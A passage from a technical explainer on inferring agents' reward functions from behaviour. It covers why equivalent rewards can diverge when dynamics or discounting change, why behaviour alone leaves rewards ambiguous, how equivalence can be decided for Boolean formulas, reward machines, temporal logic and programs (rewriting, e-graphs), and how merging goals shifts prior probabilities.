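Redistribution can also cause problems when every step was possible from the start. Suppose each of the three couriers could do another job worth 8.5, and compare that with the expected reward for sending a parcel.

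| Courier | One in 20 lost | One in 10 lost | One in 5 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants parcels to arrive (10 for arrival) | 9.5 | 9 | 8 |
| Likes sending parcels (9 either way) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Hopes they get lost (90 for a loss) | 4.5 | 9 | 18 |

The courier who hopes for losses takes the other job if the service improves to one loss in 20, and the courier who wants parcels to arrive takes it if the service worsens to one loss in five.

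Skalse and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how wrong an inferred reward can be after such a change. If we assign an arbitrary number to each state and action whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward function has exactly those numbers as its expected rewards under the new dynamics, yet differs from the original only by redistribution under the old ones.

For one state and action, the proof treats the reward for each possible next state as an unknown. The old data fix one weighted sum of these unknowns, with the old probabilities as weights, and the chosen number fixes another, with the new probabilities as weights. Two different lists of probabilities cannot be multiples of each other, because each sums to 1, so the two equations always have a common solution.

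For example, let the loss rate rise from 10% to 11%, and choose −9 as the new expected reward for sending a parcel. The solution is a reward of 189 for an arrival and −1,611 for a loss:

- at 10%: 0.9 × 189 − 0.1 × 1,611 = 9
- at 11%: 0.89 × 189 − 0.11 × 1,611 = −9

This courier is strongly averse to losing parcels, but behaves just like the other three until the service gets slightly worse. If the transition probabilities change for every state and action, redistribution can make any policy look optimal.

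### Opposite goals behind the same behaviour

Skalse and Abate also measure how different the members of an equivalence class can become, using a distance between 0 and 1 called a STARC metric. Roughly, the metric removes everything that shaping and redistribution could alter, rescales what remains to a standard length, and takes half the distance between the results. Two reward functions at distance 0 rank all policies the same way, while two at distance 1 rank them in exactly opposite order, so the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

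After any change in the dynamics, even in a single state, every equivalence class contains pairs of rewards whose distance is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, under the condition already given. Knowing that the agent's true reward is of some ordinary kind therefore doesn't help, because the data also fit other rewards that differ greatly from it in the new environment.

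To illustrate this, Skalse and Abate describe an agent on a slippery grid whose opposite edges join up. When it chooses "right", it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one-third. The other directions work in the same way. Here is a pair of reward functions of the kind they describe:

| Move | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
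| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery grid, choosing "right" has an expected reward of 1 under both functions, since (1 + 1 + 1)/3 and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 both equal 1. Choosing "left" gives −1 under both, and "up" and "down" give 0. But if the grid dries out and every move is straight, the first agent goes right and the second goes left.

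That is a big change in the dynamics. A small change needs larger rewards to have the same effect, such as the −1,611 for a lost parcel. The theorems allow this because they put no limit on the size of rewards. Suppose instead that a grammar allows only rewards between −100 and 100. The lowest possible reward for a loss is then −100, so an arrival must earn about 21 to keep the expected reward at 9. The loss rate now has to rise from 10% to about 25% before the expected reward falls to −9. A cap therefore gives some protection against small changes, but less if the agent's options are nearly equal in value, because a small shift is then enough to change its choice.

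The same mathematics applies to an observer who is wrong about the environment from the start. Suppose a softmax agent in the two-route world discounts by 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.5. The observer works out that the long route is better by 1, and looks for rewards that produce this gap at γ = 0.5. One solution is 0 for the short route, 101 for going to B and −200 for leaving B, since 101 − 0.5 × 200 = 1. At the agent's real discount factor, those rewards make the long route worth −79, so an agent with those rewards would avoid the route that the real agent usually takes.

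Skalse and Abate prove that under each of the three standard models of the agent, any error in the discount factor γ or the dynamics, however small, removes the guarantee of the right optimal policies. They find the discounting result surprising because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to determine afterwards which γ produced a given policy.

### Rewards that agree under all dynamics

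Merging goals without knowing where the agent will act requires a stricter kind of equivalence. Under Skalse and Abate's definition, two reward functions are equivalent if, from every starting state, they rank all lotteries over paths alike, including lotteries that no policy could produce. This holds exactly when the functions differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling, so successor redistribution is no longer allowed.

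Shaping and scaling keep the ranking of lotteries for the same reason that they keep the ranking of policies. To prove that no other changes keep it, take the best and the worst path from some state under the first reward function. Every other path has a return between these two, so it is as good as some lottery between them. In the two-route world with the extra "side" action, the returns are 9 for long, 8 for short and 5 for side. The short route is as good as a lottery with a 75% chance of the long route and a 25% chance of the side route. A second reward function that ranks all lotteries the same way as the first must therefore also place the short route's return three-quarters of the way from side to long. The same argument works for every path, so the second function's returns are the first function's returns multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Only shaping and scaling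 can produce this relationship.

This result keeps the discount factor fixed. Shaping designed for γ = 0.9 is not shaping for γ = 0.5 unless every state has the same potential. Equal potentials add the same constant to every reward, which is safe only if episodes never end. If both the dynamics and the discount factor might change, few reward functions can be merged except positive multiples of each other.

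The lottery definition is slightly stricter than it needs to be for changes in the dynamics. Skalse and Abate give an example of two reward functions that do not differ by shaping and scaling, yet rank all policies alike under every transition function. In a courier version of their example, one courier gets 1 if a parcel arrives and 0.5 if it gets lost, another gets 0.5 if it arrives and 1 if it gets lost, and neither gets anything for anything else. They disagree about what should happen to the parcel, but sending has a positive expected reward at any loss rate and nothing else does, so both want to send as many parcels as possible, as early as possible.

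The lottery definition separates these two by comparing a certain arrival with a certain loss. Neither courier faces that choice, since in any one world the service has only one loss rate. A second service with a different loss rate would reveal the disagreement, but using it would be a new action, and the reward functions would have to be extended to cover it. Softmax couriers would reveal the difference without any change in the environment. With a loss rate of 10%, β = 1, and a choice between sending a parcel and doing nothing, the first courier sends it about 72% of the time and the second about 63%.

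The exact condition for two reward functions to rank policies the same way under every transition function is still unknown. When only the dynamics can change, pruning can safely merge reward functions that differ only by shaping and scaling, but this may leave a few duplicates on the list.

### Whether a smaller grammar helps

The theorems about transfer cover all possible reward functions. A grammar can express far fewer, and it would avoid the problem if it contained no pairs of rewards that are equivalent in the original environment but not in the changed one. Skalse and Abate consider two restrictions, each of which removes one source of ambiguity.

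If the grammar only allows goals that reward a single step, no two goals differ by potential shaping, because shaping alters several steps at once. The theorems about discounting therefore no longer apply. The theorems about dynamics still do, since "10 if the parcel arrives" and "90 if it gets lost" both reward a single step, and the couriers with these goals stop behaving the same way as soon as the loss rate changes.

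Alternatively, suppose that rewards depend only on the state and the action. This rules out successor redistribution on its own, but Skalse and Abate point out that a mixture of shaping and redistribution survives. It replaces R(s,a) with

R(s,a) + γ × the expected value of Φ(s') − Φ(s)

which still depends only on the state and the action, but has the old dynamics built into the expected value. If the environment is deterministic, as Skalse and colleagues observe, this restriction leaves every potential shaping available.

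In the two-route world, the shaped rewards written as a function of the state and the action give 9 for choosing "long" at A, wherever it leads. If "long" starts to lead straight to the exit half the time, an agent with these rewards still values it at 9 and keeps choosing it, while the original agent values it at 4.5. When the shaped rewards also depended on the next state, they remained equivalent to the original rewards under this same change.

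Even both restrictions together are not enough. Suppose one goal gives 10 for leaving B, another gives 9 for choosing "long" at A, and both give 0 for everything else. In the original world at γ = 0.9, the long route is worth 9 and the short route 0 under either goal. If the two actions swap their effects, so that "short" leads to B and "long" leads to the exit, an agent with the first goal chooses "short", while an agent with the second still chooses "long".

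A restriction also has to be true of the agent. A grammar without next states cannot express the goal of a courier who wants parcels to arrive, so a search will return the goal of sending them instead. That answer is wrong even if it is the only one that fits. Adding states such as "parcel delivered", to which a reward can attach, gets around this, but Skalse and colleagues warn that an observer may have no data about such states.

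Skalse and Abate suggest a more hopeful, probabilistic version of the argument. If the true reward is probably simple, and the search prefers simple rewards, then only ambiguity among simple rewards matters. They leave this to future work, so the theorems don't establish how often two equivalent goals from a realistic grammar would lead to different behaviour when the environment changes.

Another option is to choose one member of the class by convention. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) does this to transfer a maximum-entropy expert's reward to an environment with different dynamics, discounting and noise. It requires the average reward in each state under a reference policy to equal a chosen number. A common special case sets the reward for one particular action to zero in every state.

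In the two-route world, we could set the rewards for the short route and for leaving B to zero. The reward for going to B must then be 1 to match the observed gap of 1. At γ = 0.5, the long route is still better under this reward function, but the agent with the original rewards takes the short one. Hao and colleagues solve the equations for both environments together, so that errors in the first have less effect on the second, and they test the method in a simulator of sepsis treatment. This gives a better estimate of what follows from the chosen reward function, but it cannot correct a convention, such as setting these rewards to zero, that is false of the expert.

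### When the agent's way of choosing is unknown too

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes an agent as a reward function paired with a planner, the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

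For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy, since a planner can ignore its input and always return the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a machine does to serve the agent's goal, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

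Here are five pairs that all produce the long route in the original two-route world.

| Planner | Rewards |
|---|---|
| Maximises return | 8, 0 and 10, as in the original |
| Minimises return | −8, 0 and −10 |
| Ignores the rewards and follows a fixed policy | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else |

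The minimising agent has reward −R, which penalises the exit, but it always chooses the route with the lowest value. It values the short route at −8 and the long one at −9, so it takes the long one. Changing the environment does not distinguish it from the original agent, which maximises R. At γ = 0.5 the values are −8 and −5, and both agents take the short route. They also both take the short route if "long" leads straight to the exit half the time, which makes the values −8 and −4.5. Minimising −R is the same as maximising R in every environment, so no behavioural test can separate the two agents.

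The last three pairs in the table copy a policy. If that policy covers only the original world, the pairs still predict the long route after γ changes, and the prediction fails. They become just as hard to refute if the policy also lists what the agent would do in every other environment.

An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as many program searches do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair, and show that this does not help. Any pair that fits the behaviour already contains enough information to compute the policy. A few extra lines of code run the planner on the reward function to get that policy, and a few more wrap it up as one of the copying pairs. These pairs are therefore about as short as any pair that fits. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward costs almost nothing either, so the minimising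 agent is about as simple as the original. (The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could always invent a language in which the correct pair is a single symbol.)

They also argue that a sensible account of a person is longer than the copying pairs, because it must capture the person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to reproduce such details. This part of the argument is a conjecture that depends on what counts as sensible, and the result about reversed signs does not rely on it.

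Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" that observation alone cannot supply, such as a view about what roughly rational behaviour looks like. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they presumably share such assumptions. Researchers who fit a softmax agent make a normative assumption when they require β to be positive. Without that requirement, changing the sign of β and all the rewards would fit the policy in the two-route world just as well.

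## Canonical forms for formulas, machines and programs: what can be decided

A search through a grammar works with the texts of goal programs, so it needs to tell from the texts whether two programs are functionally equivalent. This is easy in some grammars, takes a lot of computation in others, and is impossible in the most expressive ones.

Two programs are equivalent exactly when their canonical forms are identical, so a procedure that computes canonical forms can also test equivalence by comparing them symbol by symbol. Conversely, given a test for equivalence, a computer can find a program's canonical form by going through all texts from shortest to longest, alphabetically within each length, and returning the first one equivalent to the program. This search always ends, because the program itself is on the list. A computer can therefore find canonical forms for a grammar exactly when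 equivalence is decidable, meaning that some procedure always finishes with the right answer. Searching all texts is far too slow in practice, but there are better methods for simple grammars.

### Boolean formulas

A truth table is a canonical form for a Boolean formula. With the two atoms "touches the coin" and "is at the end wall", it has four rows. Each further atom doubles the number of rows, so 30 atoms give about a billion.

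A decision diagram is often much smaller than a truth table. To evaluate a formula with one, you check the atoms one at a time, in a fixed order, and follow the yes or no branch until you reach a result. Two rules keep the diagram small: a check is left out if both answers lead to the same place, and identical parts are stored only once. Bryant proved in 1986 that, for a given order of atoms, every Boolean function has exactly one diagram that obeys both rules. The diagram for "all 30 atoms hold" has 30 checks, while the truth table has about a billion rows.

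The order in which a decision diagram tests atoms can greatly affect its size. Take ten pairs of atoms and a goal that is satisfied if both members of at least one pair hold. The diagram needs 20 decision nodes if the two members of each pair are tested together, but 2,046 if all the first members are tested before all the second members, because it must then distinguish every combination of first members that held. For some functions, the diagram is enormous in every order.

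Testing whether two Boolean formulas are equivalent is coNP-complete. A single assignment of values to the variables on which the formulas disagree proves that they differ, and it can be checked quickly, but finding it may be hard. A method that is fast for all formulas exists only if P = NP, which is an open question. In practice, people use SAT solvers, programs that search for variable values that satisfy a list of constraints. These are fast on many formulas from real problems.

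### Merging the nodes of a reward machine

A Boolean formula describes a single moment, but many goals depend on the order of events. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) represents such goals as finite-state machines. A reward machine is in one of finitely many states, or nodes, at a time. Each event, such as "the agent picks up coffee", determines the next node and the reward. The paper's simplest example has two nodes. The machine stays in the first until the agent gets coffee, and in the second it gives a reward when the agent delivers the coffee.

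Suppose someone writes a machine for the goal of bringing both coffee and mail to the office, and the machine records which one the agent picked up first.

| Node | Coffee | Mail | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | go to Coffee only | go to Mail only | stay |
| Coffee only | stay | go to Coffee, then mail | stay |
| Mail only | go to Mail, then coffee | stay | stay |
| Coffee, then mail | stay | stay | reward 1, go to Done |
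| Mail, then coffee | stay | stay | reward 1, go to Done |
| Done | stay | stay | stay |

To find the smallest equivalent machine, we first assume that as many nodes as possible are the same, then separate them when we find a difference.

1. Group the nodes by the rewards they pay for the next event. "Coffee, then mail" and "Mail, then coffee" both pay 1 at the office. The other four pay nothing.
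2. Split a group if the same event takes its members to different groups. Among the four that pay nothing, "Coffee only" reaches the paying group when the agent gets mail, and "Mail only" reaches it when the agent gets coffee. Start and Done don't reach it in one step, so they stay together for now.
3. Repeat. Coffee now takes Start to a different group from the one it takes Done to, so these two separate as well. The two paying nodes still agree on every event.

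No more splits are possible, so we merge the two nodes that give a reward and get a machine with five nodes. Neither Start nor Done gives a reward for the next event, but they have to stay separate because the rewards for later events can differ.

This smallest machine is unique apart from the names of its nodes. Two histories are equivalent if every possible continuation earns the same rewards after both. A correct machine must be in different nodes after histories that are not equivalent, so it needs at least one node for each class of equivalent histories, and the smallest machine has exactly one. This is the Myhill–Nerode theorem applied to rewards. Numbering the nodes in the order a fixed search reaches them fixes the names, which gives a canonical form. Hopcroft's algorithm from 1971 reduces a machine with n nodes to the smallest one in time roughly proportional to n log n, if the set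 of events is fixed.

The tradeoff is that the machines are limited in what they can express. Toro Icarte and colleagues explain that a reward machine can only distinguish histories that finitely many regular expressions can distinguish. It cannot keep an unlimited count of how often the agent has visited a place.

Exact equivalence can also be too strict. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) describes an agent that mines gold and platinum and sells them at fluctuating prices. A search for a machine that reproduces every observed reward exactly finds either none or a huge one that encodes the fluctuations. Corazza and colleagues instead treat two machines as equivalent if they give the same expected reward at each step of every event sequence, and prove that such machines have the same optimal policy. This definition merges a goal that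 always gives a reward of 1 with a goal that gives 0 or 2 with equal probability.

### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic adds words such as "next", "eventually", "always" and "until" to Boolean formulas, which creates new ways to write equivalent formulas. For example, "eventually coffee, or eventually mail" is equivalent to "eventually, coffee or mail". But "eventually coffee, and eventually mail" is not equivalent to "eventually, coffee and mail", because only the first allows the two to happen at different times.

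To test whether two formulas are equivalent, one looks for a sequence of events that satisfies only one of them. A standard method builds a finite-state machine whose nodes record which parts of the formulas still have to come true, then searches it for a path that gives such a sequence. The machine can have exponentially many nodes, but the search can build nodes as it needs them and then discard them, so it uses only polynomial memory. Sistla and Clarke proved in 1985 that problems of this kind are PSPACE-complete, so they are at least as hard as the equivalence test for Boolean formulas, and probably harder.

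For records of finite length, one can also convert each formula to its smallest finite-state machine and compare the machines. This gives a canonical form, but in the worst case the number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. First-order logic over sequences of events describes the same goals as linear temporal logic, sometimes far more briefly. Equivalence is still decidable, but no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time needed to check it.

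### General programs and real-valued formulas

If goals can be arbitrary programs, no procedure can decide whether two of them are equivalent. To see why, take any computer program P and consider two goals:

- The first gives every record a score of 0.
- The second runs P for as many steps as the record is long. It gives a score of 1 if P has finished by then, and 0 otherwise.

These goals are equivalent exactly when P never finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every P whether it finishes, so no procedure can decide whether two such goals are equivalent, even though both goals always return a score. Rice's theorem of 1953 generalises this. Any property of what a program computes is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it.

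The two possible answers are not equally hard to confirm. If two goals that always return a score are different, running both on one record after another will eventually reveal the difference. If they are the same, the comparison goes on forever. For programs that may themselves run forever, no procedure can reliably confirm either answer. (If only finitely many records are possible, one can in principle try them all.)

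Formulas with real numbers can cause the same trouble without any loops. Polynomials are easy to compare, since one can multiply them out and sort the terms. For example, x·x + (x−2)(x−3)(x−4) becomes x³ − 8x² + 26x − 24, which is not x². One can also evaluate both polynomials at a random number. These two agree only at 2, 3 and 4, so a random whole number from 1 to 3,000 has a one in a thousand chance of failing to tell them apart.

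In 1968 Richardson proved that no procedure can decide whether a formula in one variable equals zero everywhere, if the formula can combine rational numbers, π, the logarithm of 2, the exponential function, sine and absolute value. It follows that no procedure can decide whether two such formulas are always equal. The main reason is that sine is zero exactly at the multiples of π, so a formula can use it to pick out the whole numbers and encode equations that no general method can solve. Reward functions for robots often contain angles and distances, so this result is relevant to ordinary goals.

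| Grammar | Canonical form | Testing equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean formulas | truth table, or decision diagram with a fixed order | coNP-complete |
| Reward machines | smallest machine with numbered nodes | about n log n steps |
| Linear temporal logic | smallest machine, for finite records | PSPACE-complete |
| Polynomials | sorted terms | fast with random numbers, with a small chance of error |
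| Real formulas with sine, exponential and absolute value | none that a computer can always find | undecidable |
| General programs | none that a computer can always find | undecidable |

A search through a rich grammar can still remove many duplicates, provided that it can tolerate missing some.

### Rewriting to a normal form

The simplest method is to apply simplification rules until none of them fits. For Boolean goals these might include

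- NOT NOT x → x
- x AND x → x
- x AND true → x

The result is a normal form. Each expression has exactly one normal form if every chain of rewriting steps ends and the order of the steps doesn't affect the result. If every rule is valid, rewriting never merges functionally different goals, but it may leave equivalent goals separate if the rules don't cover the reason they are equivalent. For example, "c AND w" and "NOT (NOT c OR NOT w)" remain separate under these three rules.

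Commutative operators, whose two sides can be swapped, need special treatment. The rule x AND y → y AND x is valid, but it turns "get rice and get onions" into "get onions and get rice" and back again forever. The usual remedy is to swap two parts only if they are in the wrong order, for example, if they are not in alphabetical order. For longer chains, one can remove the brackets, sort the parts and delete repetitions. Every way of asking for rice and onions then becomes "get onions and get rice".

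*ImageEye* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies this to unfinished programs. The system learns to edit photographs from a few demonstrations, building programs from the top down with holes for the parts it has not chosen yet. "The daughter's face, together with [hole]" and "[hole], together with the daughter's face" lead to the same finished programs, so the system keeps only the one in canonical form, which can save it from building all the completions of the other.

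Barnaby and colleagues also run the finished parts of each program on the demonstration photographs before rewriting it. Suppose a program selects "faces that are smiling with open eyes, together with [hole]", but no smiling face in those photographs has open eyes. The first part then selects nothing, so the whole program simplifies to the hole. This prunes much more, but it replaces functional equivalence with observational equivalence, which only guarantees the same results on the demonstration photographs. If someone demonstrates an edit on three photographs and applies it to several hundred, the rest may well include a smiling face with open eyes.

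### Searching only normal forms

Instead of writing a duplicate and then discarding it, a search can use a grammar that contains only normal forms, as Shepherd, Kammar and Polgreen do in *NSynC* (2026). Their language has functions, pairs and case distinctions, but no loops or recursion. In this language "a AND b" is short for "if a then b else false", and its expanded form could be either of these:

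- if a then (if b then true else false) else false
- if b then (if a then true else false) else false

NSynC puts all possible tests in a fixed order and requires each test to come later in that order than the tests that enclose it. If a comes before b, only the version that tests a first is allowed. NSynC also rejects a test whose two branches are identical. For Boolean programs, these are essentially the rules for decision diagrams, with the diagram written out as a tree.

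Shepherd and colleagues prove that every program in the language has exactly one normal form under these rules, so two normal forms are equivalent only if their text is identical. To find "a AND b" from its four input-output examples, the search first tests a, which divides the examples into two pairs. If a is false, both outputs are false, so that branch is finished. If a is true, the outputs differ, and the only test left is b.

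They compared NSynC with their own version of Myth, an earlier system that removes some duplicates but not all, on 166 randomly generated problems. NSynC was 8.93 times as fast on average (geometric mean), but it solved only 104 of the problems, against 141 for the other system. Shepherd and colleagues explain that a fixed order of tests sometimes requires more branches, and the search needs at least one example for each branch. For instance, "if b then a else d" has four final branches if b comes first. If a has to come first, it has six:

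- if a is true: b true; b false and d true; b false and d false
- if a is false: the same three

A canonical form can therefore be longer than other ways to write the same program, and a search with few examples may miss it.

### Keeping every version in an e-graph

Rewriting replaces the old expression, so an early step can block a better one later. *egg* (Willsey, Nandi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of (a × 2)/2. If a compiler first replaces a × 2 with a shift of the binary digits, which is faster, the two 2s can no longer cancel.

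An e-graph avoids this by storing all the versions. It groups equivalent expressions into classes, and each operation refers to classes rather than to particular expressions. Equality saturation fills the e-graph by applying every rule wherever it fits. For (a × 2)/2, this works as follows.

1. At the start a, 2, a × 2 and (a × 2)/2 each have their own class.
2. The rule (x × y)/z → x × (y/z) adds a × (2/2) to the class of (a × 2)/2.
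3. The rule x/x → 1 puts 1 in the same class as 2/2.
4. Because of this, the rule x × 1 → x now fits a × (2/2), and the class of the whole expression merges with the class of a.
5. When no rule adds anything new, the e-graph is saturated. A last step, called extraction, picks the cheapest expression in the class, which is a.

When two classes merge, larger expressions that differ only in those parts must merge too. Commutative operators are no longer a problem, because the first swap adds the other order to the class and the second adds nothing, so the program can stop applying that rule.

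An e-graph can store many expressions in little space because its operations refer to classes. *Semantic foundations of equality saturation* (Suciu, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives an example that translates into goals. If we combine the atom c with itself by AND, then combine the result with itself, and do so once more, the formula written out in full has seven ANDs. Since x AND x is equivalent to x OR x, each AND could also be an OR, so there are 2⁷ = 128 versions. The e-graph stores them all in four classes with seven entries.

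Saturation may never happen. For example, the goal of visiting a charger infinitely often can be written R(charger), where R(x) means "x happens infinitely often". If N(x) means "x happens at the next step", then R(x) is equivalent to R(N(x)), because shifting an endless series of visits by one step leaves it endless. But x and N(x) are different conditions, so they need separate classes. The rule R(x) → R(N(x)) therefore adds R(N(charger)), then R(N(N(charger))), and so on forever. Suciu and colleagues show that rules of this form require an infinite e-graph. The reverse rule, R(N(x)) → R(x), solves the problem in this case because it only makes formulas shorter.

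In general, no procedure can tell whether equality saturation will finish. Suciu and colleagues prove that, for a single starting expression, this is as hard as deciding whether a program halts. One can confirm that a run finishes by waiting for it to do so, but there is no general way to confirm that it never will. Deciding whether a set of rules finishes for every starting expression is harder still, and no procedure can reliably confirm either answer. Suciu and colleagues also show that saturation is guaranteed to finish if, roughly, the rules don't form a cycle in which new expressions keep producing deeper ones. If the complete e-graph is finite, saturation always reaches it in finitely many steps.

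In their paper on *rEGGression*, a tool for exploring formulas fitted to data, De França and Kronberger (2025) say that saturation is often impossible to reach, and they include a time limit in their description of the method. If the rules are valid, a run that stops early won't merge formulas that aren't equivalent, but it may leave some equivalent ones separate.

Even a saturated e-graph may miss equivalences if its rules work in only one direction. With only the rule a → b, a run that starts from a puts a and b in the same class, but a run that starts from b never produces a. Suciu and colleagues show that if every rule has the same variables on both sides and is applied in both directions, and the run finishes, the e-graph decides exactly which expressions are equal under the rules. Extraction with a fixed way to break ties then gives a canonical form.

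### Inferring a reward machine from behaviour

The methods so far compare goals that someone has written down. An observer who wants to infer a reward machine sees neither the rewards nor the machine's current node. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, work out what such an observer can learn about a maximum-entropy agent in a known environment.

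One example is an agent that patrols four rooms in the order A, B, C, D, on a grid of 16 cells. Its action in a cell of room B depends on its history. If it has already visited A, it should go to C next, but if it started in B, it still has to visit A. The prefix tree policy records this dependence by giving the probability of every action for each cell and each sequence of events that can lead there. Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if they lead the agent to the same prefix tree policy. Policy equivalence is a form of behavioural equivalence.

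If the agent acts differently in the same cell after two histories, the machine must be in different nodes after them. Shehab and colleagues turn this fact into a problem for a SAT solver:

1. For each pair of nodes and each event, a Boolean variable states whether that event moves the machine from the first node to the second. A machine with four nodes and four events needs 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 variables.
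2. The constraints require every event to lead from each node to exactly one node, and every pair of histories with different behaviour to end in different nodes.
3. The solver tries one node, then two, and so on, and stops at the first size that works.
4. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning then finds rewards for this machine that explain the agent's actions.

Although histories can be arbitrarily long, the observer needs only those of up to S × u² events, where S is the number of environment states and u is the maximum number of nodes in the machine. When the true machine and the learned machine run side by side, there are at most S × u² combinations of an environment state, a node of the true machine and a node of the learned machine. A longer history must visit some combination twice, and cutting out the events between the two visits leaves the final combination unchanged. Therefore,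 if two long histories expose an error in the learned machine, two short ones expose it too.

For the patrol, this bound is 16 × 4² = 256 events, but histories of up to 6 events were enough. The solver found six machines, one for each possible renaming of the true machine's nodes. A hallway between the rooms lengthened the necessary event sequences, and the observer then succeeded with histories of up to 9 events. In a task with three coloured blocks, where the agent had to build three arrangements in order, the method again recovered the true machine up to renaming. These examples assume the observer knows the exact probability of every action after every history. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) added a robotic arm and real data from experiments with mice in the published version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*.

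In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), the observer doesn't know which cells produce which events either, so the solver has to find the labels and the machine together. Histories of S × u² steps are still enough. In a warehouse task, the agent repeatedly visited a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. From histories of up to 9 steps, the solver found 12 solutions, all renamings of the true one. For the patrol it found 36, also all renamings.

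Comparing all these histories takes about 25 gigabytes of memory for the patrol, so Shehab and colleagues also choose which histories to compare. They look for two histories that lead to the same node in about half of the remaining candidate machines and to different nodes in the other half, and then check how the agent acts after each. If it acts differently, they eliminate the machines in which both histories lead to the same node. If it acts the same, they eliminate nothing, since an agent may act the same in two different nodes. In the warehouse, this method found the true solutions by a depth of 12 steps in all 15 trials when they compared 100 candidates at a time. Randomly chosen histories had still not narrowed the candidates down at a depth of 20.

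### What the smallest machine can leave out

Shehab and colleagues report one task in which the smallest machine is not the true one. The agent has to build block arrangement a and then b, without passing through a bad arrangement d. If it succeeds, it earns 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through d, it earns 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. The true machine has four nodes, including one for success and one for failure. In both, the agent acts at random because its actions no longer affect its reward.

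The solver finds more than 1,000 machines that fit the behaviour when it is allowed four nodes, but only one, apart from renaming, when it is allowed three. The three-node machine merges success with failure. It can still explain the agent's choices if it gives the whole reward for success at once, because at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 at every step is worth the same as a single reward of 10.

Now suppose the table gets a button that ends the task. An agent with the true machine would lose a stream of rewards by pressing the button after a success, but no reward by pressing it after a failure. The three-node machine is in the same node after a success as after a failure, so an agent with that machine must treat the button the same way in both cases, whatever rewards we assign.

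A machine can also lose structure because some event sequences never occur. Take the goal of bringing coffee and mail to the office, and suppose the agent can reach the mail room only by walking past the coffee machine, where it always picks up coffee. Three nodes are then enough: one for before the agent has the mail, one for when it has the mail and will get a reward of 1 at the office, and one for when it is done. The three-node machine gives the same rewards as the five-node one on every event sequence possible in this building, but coffee no longer appears in it. In a building where the mail room is next to the entrance, an agent with the smaller machine would deliver the mail without coffee and still get the reward.

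The guarantee of a unique smallest machine also no longer holds here, because it relied on comparing the nodes on all event sequences. If some sequences never occur, there may be several smallest machines, and finding even one is NP-hard. In the first building, a solver that stops at the first size that works would never reach five nodes. Longer histories from that building would not change this, because the two machines are policy-equivalent there.

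## What merging does to the probability of each goal

A search that deletes duplicates can also change how probable the remaining goals are. The usual method gives every text a prior weight, its weight before any behaviour is observed. A function that the grammar can express in many ways then gets the combined weight of all its texts. If the search keeps one text and deletes the rest, the function loses most of that weight, although nobody has learned anything about the agent. Adding the deleted texts' weights to the remaining text prevents this, provided that the texts are functionally equivalent.

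*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) merges programs in a system that infers Python functions from input-output examples. The prior weight of a program text is the probability that a language model writes it. The system samples about 110 texts per problem, groups those that give the same outputs on a fixed set of inputs, and adds up the weights in each group. It then asks for the correct output on the input it expects to be most informative, and stops when one group has more than half of the total weight. Without grouping, it might never stop, since four equally weighted texts for the same function can each have at most a quarter of the weight, however many answers it receives.

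### Three ways to weight the coin and the wall

In the game level where the coin always lies at the end wall, 12 formulas of up to size 4 are true exactly when c ("touches the coin") and w ("is at the end wall") both hold. The goal c has four texts (c, NOT NOT c, c AND c, and c OR c), and w has the corresponding four. The goals c AND w and c OR w have two texts each, one for each order.

Suppose the record matches this pattern of verdicts, and we want to know whether the agent's goal would also give "yes" for a coin away from the wall. Of the four goals, only c and (c OR w) would.

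| Weighting | c | w | c AND w | c OR w | "Yes" for a coin away from the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for each text | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Equal for each function | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| One survivor for the whole class | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

The bottom row shows the result when the search merges observationally equivalent goals and treats the survivor as the only explanation. Adding up the weights doesn't help here, because it gives the survivor all the weight of goals that lead to different predictions. A search that goes through formulas by size and then alphabetically keeps c, so it predicts "yes" with certainty. If someone had called the wall "b" instead of "w", the same search would have predicted "no" with certainty.

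The first two rows agree only because the coin and the wall are symmetric in this question. Suppose the answer is "yes", which leaves c and c OR w. The probability of another "yes" when the agent stands at the wall with no coin is then 1/3 with equal weights for texts and 1/2 with equal weights for functions.

### When longer texts weigh less

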